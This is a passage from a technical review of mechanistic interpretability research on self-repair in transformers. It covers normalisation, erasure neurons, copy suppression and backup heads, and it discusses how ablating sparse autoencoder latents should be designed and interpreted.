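Part of the repair doesn't require any head or neuron to change. Suppose the final vector is h = (3, 4), and the model divides h by its length, then adds the two coordinates to get the output. The length is 5, so the output is 7/5 = 1.4.

Removing the first coordinate leaves (0, 4). If the divisor stays frozen at 5, the output is 0.8, a drop of 0.6. If the model recomputes the divisor as 4, the output is 1, a drop of only 0.4. Normalisation has offset a third of the direct effect by scaling up the remaining coordinate.

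Rushing and Nanda derive the general formula. If S′ is the divisor after the ablation and no other component changes,

total effect = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect.

In the example, this is 0.25 × 1.4 − 1.25 × 0.6 = −0.4. Subtracting the direct effect gives the repair, which simplifies to (S/S′ − 1) times the logit that remains when the divisor is frozen, which is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 here. So normalisation repairs a positive logit only if the ablation shortens the vector. Removing a contribution that points against the rest of the vector can lengthen the vector and make the loss worse.

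For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Resampling shortened the vector on 91% of these tokens, mean ablation on 99% and zero ablation on 100%. Even small changes can matter. For example, if S/S′ is 1.02, rescaling alone widens a 10-logit gap between two tokens by 0.2 logits.

They estimate that normalisation offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. They capped each token's share between 0 and 100% for this estimate, because the uncapped shares were often extreme, and they treat the result as only a rough indication.

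Other experiments suggest that normalisation plays a smaller role. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* froze the normalisation, the importance of the backup heads still grew by about 80% as much as it had without freezing. Ahmad and colleagues altered the neurons that carry a true-or-false judgement and measured how neurons and other small components responded. They found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response.

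For a single latent, S/S′ depends on the direction of the latent's contribution. If the contribution has 5% of the final vector's length and is at right angles to the rest, removing it gives S/S′ = 1.001, which is negligible. If it points the same way as the rest, S/S′ is 1.05. Freezing the final divisor in both runs shows how much of the measured repair comes from the change in that divisor.

### Neurons that write against a signal

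Some later components normally reduce a logit that earlier ones have raised. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, leaving a net increase of 0.3. Removing the early component also stops the neuron from subtracting 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The direct effect is −1, the total effect is −0.3, and the self-repair is 0.7.

McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers in their model tended to lower the logit of the top token, an effect they call erasure. After an ablation, these layers lowered it less. When they ablated early layers, attention accounted for much of the response, but when they ablated layer 23, nearly all of it came from these MLP layers.

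Rushing and Nanda traced self-repair to individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and, on each token, found the neuron that compensated most for the loss. This neuron usually had a negative direct effect before the ablation and a less negative one afterwards, even though the MLP layer as a whole was promoting the correct token. In Llama-7B, the top neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

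Choosing the best of 11,008 neurons after seeing the results makes each one look more important than it is. Many other neurons changed slightly in opposite directions, so their changes partly cancelled. The neurons that contributed most also differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related pattern without ablating anything. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to undo part of the previous layer's output. The cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 and was as low as −0.4.

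When Patrawala and colleagues scaled up a layer's output, the next layer wrote more strongly in the opposite direction, roughly in proportion to the scaling, so the correction depends on that output. When they removed the output, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing vector, most strongly in early layers.

They also calculated how a layer responds to small changes along the fifty directions that contributed most to the previous layer's output, which together accounted for a little over 15% of that output's variance. The responses clustered around −1 and +0.5. If a latent contributes 2 units along a direction with a response of −1, removing it makes the next layer write 2 units more along that direction, which replaces the whole loss. With a response of +0.5, the next layer writes 1 unit less, so 3 units are missing.

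Projecting a decoder direction onto the vocabulary would therefore exaggerate the role of a latent in the first group, because the next layer normally cancels the latent's contribution. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that many sparse autoencoder latents may be of this kind, but they didn't measure any. Testing the idea would require calculating the next layer's response along each decoder direction, and this calculation may be inaccurate for large ablations.

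### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain one case of erasure in detail. Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small works in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. The head detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more likely.

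If a researcher ablates the components responsible for the first step, the head has less to detect. It attends less to the earlier word and suppresses that word less, so its logit partly recovers.

The model's weights support this account. For 96% of the vocabulary, the head attends most strongly to a token when the model is predicting that same token. For 85%, attending to a token makes it one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most. An ablation that removed everything the head does except this behavior kept 77% of the head's effect on predictions.

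On the task with Mary and John, McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and added up the changes in the direct effects of later heads. This head and a similar one in layer 11 accounted for 39% of the repair. A latent that promotes copying a word from earlier in the text could trigger the same response, because these heads respond to the prediction in the residual stream regardless of which component put it there.

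### Backup components

By contrast, the backup name movers attend less to "Mary" while the name movers are predicting it. When the name movers are ablated, the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to distinguish backup from erasure. The output is y = x + f, where x normally equals an input u and f comes from a later component. In erasure, f is always −x, so y is 0 with or without x. In backup, f is 0 when x has its normal value and u when x is zeroed, so y is u either way. Zeroing x has a total effect of zero in both cases, but the output contains the information that x supplied only in the backup case.

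It isn't clear what the backup heads detect. McDougall and colleagues removed from these heads' input the part of the name movers' effect that lies along the unembedding vector of the right name. This made little difference for most backup heads, so the signal they respond to lies mainly in other directions. Projecting a latent onto the vocabulary may therefore fail to predict whether backup heads will respond to its removal.

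Backup heads respond to the loss of particular components, not to damage in general. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked heads by how much more important they became after the name movers were removed. The ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.40 when the study instead removed other sets of three heads that matched the name movers in depth, damage and size of output change. Kousar and Zia also found that compensation in an image model depended on what the removed block had computed, not just on the size of the edit.

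Some behaviours may have no such backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use to distinguish living from non-living things, then searched for replacements with the same method. It found no strong compact circuit in any of the models, though the search could have missed a backup spread over many components.

### Why self-repair might exist

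Models never lose components in normal use, so it isn't obvious why they should be robust to ablation. Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 small developed backups because it was trained with dropout. But the model in *The Hydra Effect* repaired itself despite being trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. It might still strengthen some mechanisms. McDougall and colleagues found only weaker copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, although those models also differ from GPT-2 in using separate matrices for input and output tokens. By contrast, the correction between neighbouring layers is absent from GPT-2 and Phi, whose designs include dropout.

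McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates may occasionally break a component, which would have an effect similar to dropout. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Alternatively, repair may be a side effect of something useful, as it clearly is with normalisation. Copy suppression may exist to prevent overconfident predictions, since removing the direct effect of head 7 changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues caution that this could be incidental, and that the head may have developed to stop earlier layers from copying words too readily. Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that compensating components don't react to an ablation at all, because they were already opposing the ablated component.

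Rushing and Nanda discuss a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer improves a running guess at the next token. If several heads can perform the same task, the first one performs it and leaves a signal that the task is done. Removing that head leaves the task undone, so a later head performs it.

In support, they describe a head in GPT-2 medium that contributes less when they add its own output to its input, as if the job were already done. Backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, so they aren't only backups. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, those heads began copying the name.

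Other evidence fits less well. Rushing and Nanda noticed that self-repair didn't seem to occur for induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, or for heads that attend to the previous token. Some heads contribute more when they receive their own output. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found that, in transformers that make predictions from tables of data, later layers compensated for the loss of a middle or late layer but not an early one. This may be because early layers do work that no later layer can repeat.

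Depth had the opposite effect in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), which erased a signal from the residual stream at several points in a merged model. Erasing it early had almost no effect on the output, but erasing it late had a lasting effect because fewer layers remained to rebuild it. The experiment left the early layers intact. Ablating a latent is closer to this experiment than skipping a layer is, since the rest of the model can still recompute the same information from the text.

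### What researchers have measured on latents

Nearly all the evidence comes from larger or different units.

| Study | What the researchers removed or changed | Compared direct and total effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Three attention heads together | Yes |
| McGrath and colleagues | Whole attention and MLP layers | Yes |
| Rushing and Nanda | Single attention heads | Yes |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Neurons and other directions in the weights | No, total effects only |
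| Patrawala and colleagues | Outputs of whole layers | No, response of the next layer only |
| Hoang and colleagues | Sets of autoencoder latents | No, total effects only |

No published study appears to have measured self-repair after ablating a single latent by comparing its direct and total effects. McGrath and colleagues listed a hydra effect for features as an open question in 2023, and it still seems to be open.

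Existing experiments on latents don't show how much later layers repair. When Hoang and colleagues removed nine latents together, accuracy fell so far that any repair was clearly far from complete. But without a measurement of the direct effect, we can't tell whether later layers offset half of the damage or none of it. Cho and colleagues came closer by reading logits from the residual stream at the ablated layer as well as at the output. However, the early reading leaves out everything that later layers add and uses a different normalisation, so subtracting one result from the other wouldn't give the amount of self-repair.

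Self-repair probably affects latent ablations too, because later layers receive only the edited vector. If removing a latent and removing a head changed the residual stream in exactly the same way, later layers would respond identically. But most latents make much smaller contributions than a head, often in middle layers, where the direct effect on the logits may be slight. The 70% and 30% figures therefore can't be used to correct the results of latent ablations.

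To measure self-repair, a researcher could choose latents with sizeable direct effects at the final token, compute the direct and total effects of ablating each one, and then freeze later heads and MLP layers one at a time at their original outputs. If freezing a component moved the total effect towards the direct effect, that component would be responsible for some of the repair. Repeating this with random edits of the same length would show whether the response was specific to the latent.

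## Whether compensation is a reaction, and what a necessity test can show

Researchers who ablate a latent and see almost no change in the output often conclude that the model doesn't use it. This argument has four premises:

1. The ablation removed the information that the latent carried.
2. Nothing else was already supplying that information.
3. Later layers did not offset the loss.
4. The output measure would have shown a change.

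Self-repair casts doubt only on the premise about later layers. How much doubt depends on whether those layers, when they seem to compensate, are reacting to damage or performing their usual computation on a changed input.

### Used, necessary and sufficient

Ablation tests whether a latent is necessary for an output on a given input, meaning that removing the latent changes that output. It does not test whether the latent is sufficient, meaning that inserting its activation into a run that lacks it produces the output. It also does not test whether the latent is used, meaning that the computation leading to the output in an ordinary run draws on the latent's contribution.

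A latent can be used without being necessary. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) borrows an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Neither throw was necessary, but it would be odd to say that neither broke the bottle.

Patching a direction can also change the output even if the model doesn't ordinarily use that direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024. Suppose the residual stream is (x, y), where x is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers read only y, which is always 0 in ordinary runs. A researcher takes the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 and, on a true statement, replaces the vector's component along it with the one from a false statement. This changes the vector from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The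 output changes only because y is now −1, which activates a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs.

Necessity also comes in degrees. Cho and colleagues found that removing single-word latents significantly lowered the logits of their words in 178 of 208 layers, across seven pairings of model and autoencoder. This shows that the logits depend on the latents, but a model will often predict the same word even when its logit is slightly lower. They also advise against assuming that a finding of necessity in one family of autoencoders will hold in another.

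### Where the argument can fail

The ablation may not have removed the information. The error term may still contain it, attention may already have copied it to another token, or replacing the latent's activation with its task mean may preserve whatever the latent contributes on every prompt. Zeroing the latent also removes nothing if it never fired on the test prompts.

Another latent may have been supplying the same information, like the second rock. Mueller thinks that ablating components one at a time probably misses many causes for this reason, but also notes that, as of 2024, nobody had found a group of components in a large language model that was redundant in this strict sense. The effects of causes in neural networks usually add up, so each cause has some measurable effect of its own. Ma, Mei and Sala likewise found that the effects of removing several latents are mostly additive.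 Redundancy is therefore more likely to shrink a latent's measured effect than to hide it completely.

A backup differs from the second rock because the first cause normally prevents the backup from having an effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that such a backup can be impossible to detect in the unmodified model. In the earlier example, the output is z_1 + z_2 − z_1 z_2, and we can treat latent 1 as the main component and latent 2 as its backup, with both activations at 1. Ablating latent 2 alone doesn't change the output, and the gradient with respect to z_2 is zero, as both would be for an irrelevant latent. We can tell latent 2 from an irrelevant latent only after ablating latent 1, because ablating latent 2 then lowers the output from 1 to 0.

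Finally, the output measure may miss the change because it is too coarse or taken too far downstream. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a latent can affect a later latent that matters for the output and still have no overall effect on the output.

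Marks and colleagues found a latent in layer 3 of Pythia-70M that promotes the next item in a numbered list, but their circuit didn't show what activated it. Mueller repeated their method using that latent's activation as the output measure, and found a chain from latents for particular numbers, through latents for sequences of numbers, to latents for increasing sequences. Someone who measured only the model's answer could have dismissed some of these latents as unused.

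### The dose scale

Ahmad and colleagues argue that components that seem to compensate for an ablation were already counteracting the signal, and do so less once the ablation weakens it.

They tested this on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the correct answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's. In each model they identified a core of one or two neurons. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner prompt cut the margin by 53–57%.

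To compare different replacement values, they put them all on one scale:

dose = 2(m − v)/D.

Here v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the unit's activations on the two prompts, and D is its activation on the partner prompt minus its activation on the original prompt. Leaving the activation unchanged gives a dose of 1, setting it to the midpoint gives 0, and setting it to the partner's activation gives −1. A dose below −1 moves the activation past the partner's value, and a dose above 1 moves it further from the partner's value than it started.

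The formula only changes the units, so we can apply it to a latent. If the latent's activation is 6 on the prompt and 2 on the prompt's partner, then m = 4 and D = −4, and zeroing the latent gives a dose of 2 × 4/(−4) = −2. The table also includes a mean ablation, with a mean of 4.

| Activation on the prompt | Activation on its partner | Dose from zeroing | Dose from mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
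| 6 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 6 | 1 | −0.33 |
| 6 | 5 | −11 | −3 |

If a latent's activation is 6 on the original prompt and 2 on its partner, zeroing it on the original prompt overshoots the counterfactual value of 2. Zeroing it on the partner prompt increases the original difference between the two. But if the latent is inactive on the partner prompt, zeroing it on the original prompt gives a dose of exactly −1, the same edit as swapping in the partner's activation. Mueller considers zero a reasonable replacement for sparse latents because it is their default value. The dose scale supports this for a latent that fires on only one of the two prompts, but not for one that fires on both.

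At a dose of −1, the later layers receive the value that normally goes with the opposite answer. The neutral dose of 0 would require an activation of 3, a value this latent might never take on its own.

A large dose doesn't necessarily mean a large edit, as the bottom row shows. Zeroing removes 6 units of activation there, as in the top row, so the residual stream changes by the same amount. The dose is much larger only because the latent's activations on the two prompts hardly differ. If they are equal, the dose is undefined.

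In the experiments, mean ablation gave doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value. Resampling from a balanced set of task prompts should give a dose near 1 or −1 with equal probability, depending on whether the sampled statement is true or false. Two researchers who ablate the same unit on the same prompt may therefore be testing quite different things.

### An intervention within an intervention

To find out how a later component r behaves at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues do the following:

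1. Set the core to that dose on the original prompt and record the margin.
2. Set the core to the same dose on the partner prompt and record r's activation.
3. Repeat step 1 with r's activation replaced by the value from step 2, and record the new margin.

The contribution of r is the margin in step 1 minus the margin in step 3. It is positive if r supports the correct verdict and negative if r opposes it. For doses between −1 and 1, they propose that this contribution follows an affine law, meaning a straight line that need not pass through zero:

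contribution of r = own_r + γ_r × dose.

The intercept own_r comes from information that reaches r by other routes, and it can differ between true and false statements. The slope γ_r measures r's response to the core. If the slope is negative, r is called a counterweight, and if it is positive, a relay.

A component with fixed weights can produce such a line without reacting to damage. Suppose the core's signal c is 1 on a true statement and −1 on its false partner, and a later neuron always adds −0.5c to the margin (the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False"). On the true statement, the margin is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Giving the neuron its activation from the false statement raises the margin to 1.5, so the neuron's contribution is −1.

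If we swap the core's signal, the margin becomes −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. On the partner prompt, the neuron now adds −0.5. Substituting that value lowers the margin to −1.5, so the neuron's contribution is −0.5 − (−1.5) = +1. With the core's signal at the midpoint, the contribution is zero. The neuron seems to switch from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it, but its weight is −0.5 in every case.

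### What the experiments found

The researchers examined 81 directions downstream of the cores, including neurons, single channels of attention heads and singular directions of weight matrices. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. The 52 to 16 split is weak evidence about components in general, because the researchers chose directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

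One counterweight neuron in Mistral lowered the margin on true statements by 0.77 logits in the original run and raised it by 0.02 when the core was fully swapped. Its fitted line gives effects of −0.80 and −0.01 for these two cases. So within the range of the law, the neuron mostly stopped lowering the margin and hardly began to raise it.

The researchers fitted the lines to measurements at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% of the variance in the new measurements for Mistral, 80% for Gemma and about 90% for the other two models. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments gave about a quarter of the lines' squared error, and a curve through the three fitted points gave even less. The responses are therefore smooth and roughly straight, with a slight but real bend. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off and the law no longer holds.

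The model's weights partly predict the size of a slope. For each downstream direction, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between the vector that a core neuron writes and the vectors that the direction reads. This similarity had a rank correlation of 0.55–0.82 with the size of the slope, depending on the model. It can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also correlates about as well with a direction's contribution in the unmodified model, so it may not be specific to the slope.

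Normalisation multiplies everything by a positive number, so it can't turn an opposing contribution into a supporting one. But the 4.5% limit on its share comes from only three directions and may not apply to zero ablation. Deleting a contribution is more likely to shorten the vector than swapping a neuron's value, which replaces one contribution with another.

In GPT-2 small, they used two of the name movers as the core and tested ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights. The copy-suppression head had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. Five of the seven were backup name movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13, but two other backup name movers had slopes indistinguishable from zero.

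The tenth head had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers swapped the copy-suppression head together with the core. As expected, none of the heads beyond the swap's reach passed the test. This control is somewhat fragile, though. When the researchers refitted the lines without the original run, one unreachable head passed and two reachable heads stopped passing.

### Reaction or fixed response

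Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is too noisy to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that some of the variation arises because the dose of an ablation varies between prompts. This is plausible, but they didn't reanalyse the earlier experiments. That would be difficult because ordinary text has no partner prompt and so no defined dose.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the backup heads were already promoting the right name before the ablation, and their contribution grew as the study removed more of the name movers. This gradual rise from a nonzero starting point is compatible with a fixed response to the name movers' signal, although the paper treats the backup heads as dormant components that activate when the name movers fail.

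Each component computes the same function of its input before and after an ablation, so in one sense no component reacts. It is more useful to ask what that function looks like. The response may be roughly proportional to the signal over its normal range, or flat until the signal disappears. Ahmad and colleagues found mostly proportional responses among the components they chose, but they acknowledge that others could switch on only after an ablation.

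The difference matters for the necessity argument. In the earlier example, a neuron subtracts 0.7 whenever another component adds 1 to a logit. Ablating the component lowers the logit by 0.3, which is also the component's net effect in ordinary use, so its direct effect of 1 overstates its importance. If instead a backup adds 0.7 only after the component is ablated, the logit again falls by 0.3, but the component was supplying the full 1 in the ordinary run, so the ablation effect understates its role there.

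Applying the affine law to latents is an inference, because the evidence comes from neurons, attention heads and directions in the weights. Apart from the GPT-2 test, that evidence covers a single true-or-false task, measured at one token. The inference has some basis, since a neuron that opposes a signal in the residual stream receives the same vector whether a neuron or a latent accounts for that signal. But the core neurons carried about half of the verdict, and most latents carry far less. Even in models with a two-neuron core, changing one of the neurons moved only some of the downstream directions. The response to a single latent may therefore often be too small to measure.

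### Designs that control for compensation

**Freezing later components.** Holding every later component at its original output leaves only the latent's direct effect. This prevents compensation, but it also stops later layers from using the latent normally, so a latent that works entirely through them will appear to do nothing. Freezing only a few suspected components is more informative. After removing the name movers, *Conditional Co-Ablation* froze the eight heads it had ranked highest as backups, and the correct name's lead fell by a further 0.90 logits. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. The comparison shows that changes in the backup heads preserve the answer, but not whether those heads respond in proportion or switch on.

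Freezing the normalisation divisor at its original value removes one source of compensation but leaves attention heads and MLP layers free to respond. Rushing and Nanda freeze all later components, once with the divisor frozen too and once without, and take the difference as the share of compensation due to normalisation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, freezing the divisors also made backup heads easier to identify, raising the identification score from 0.94 to 0.98.

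Ablating suspected compensators as well as the original target tests whether they matter more once the target is gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures the effect of ablating each candidate before and after removing the name movers, then subtracts the first effect from the second. The scores for finding the known backup heads show that this comparison is important.

| What the ranking uses | Score |
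|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.60 |
| Best gradient-based estimate on the intact model | 0.67 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers have gone | 0.76 |
| Growth in effect between the two | 0.94 |

The method needs two runs per candidate and two shared runs, so 100 candidate latents would take 202 runs for each prompt. The researcher must already know which latent or set to remove first. A growing effect can also come from redundancy rather than self-repair. With the output z_1 + z_2 − z_1 z_2, removing latent 2 changes the output more after latent 1 is removed, even though latent 2's activation never changes. The evidence is weaker outside GPT-2's backup heads. Across twelve further tests, the growth scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with repair measured by freezing.

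Lowering a latent's activation in steps can show whether a later component responds in proportion to the reduction or only once the activation is near zero. The researcher should measure the component's contribution at each step as well as the model's output, because several responses can cancel in the output. A few steps may not distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve, and the component could still have a threshold outside the tested range.

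Matched-prompt patching replaces a latent's activation with its value on a partner prompt. The dose is always −1, so the edit means the same thing on every pair. Later components can still compensate, and the method misses anything the latent contributes equally to both prompts. Mueller recommends also raising a component's activation when it is inactive, which can reveal a redundant cause that ablation missed. But if this changes the output, the effect may travel through a pathway that is normally inactive, as in the case Makelov and colleagues found. To rule this out, the researcher would need to check that the later components carrying the effect also respond to the latent in ordinary runs.
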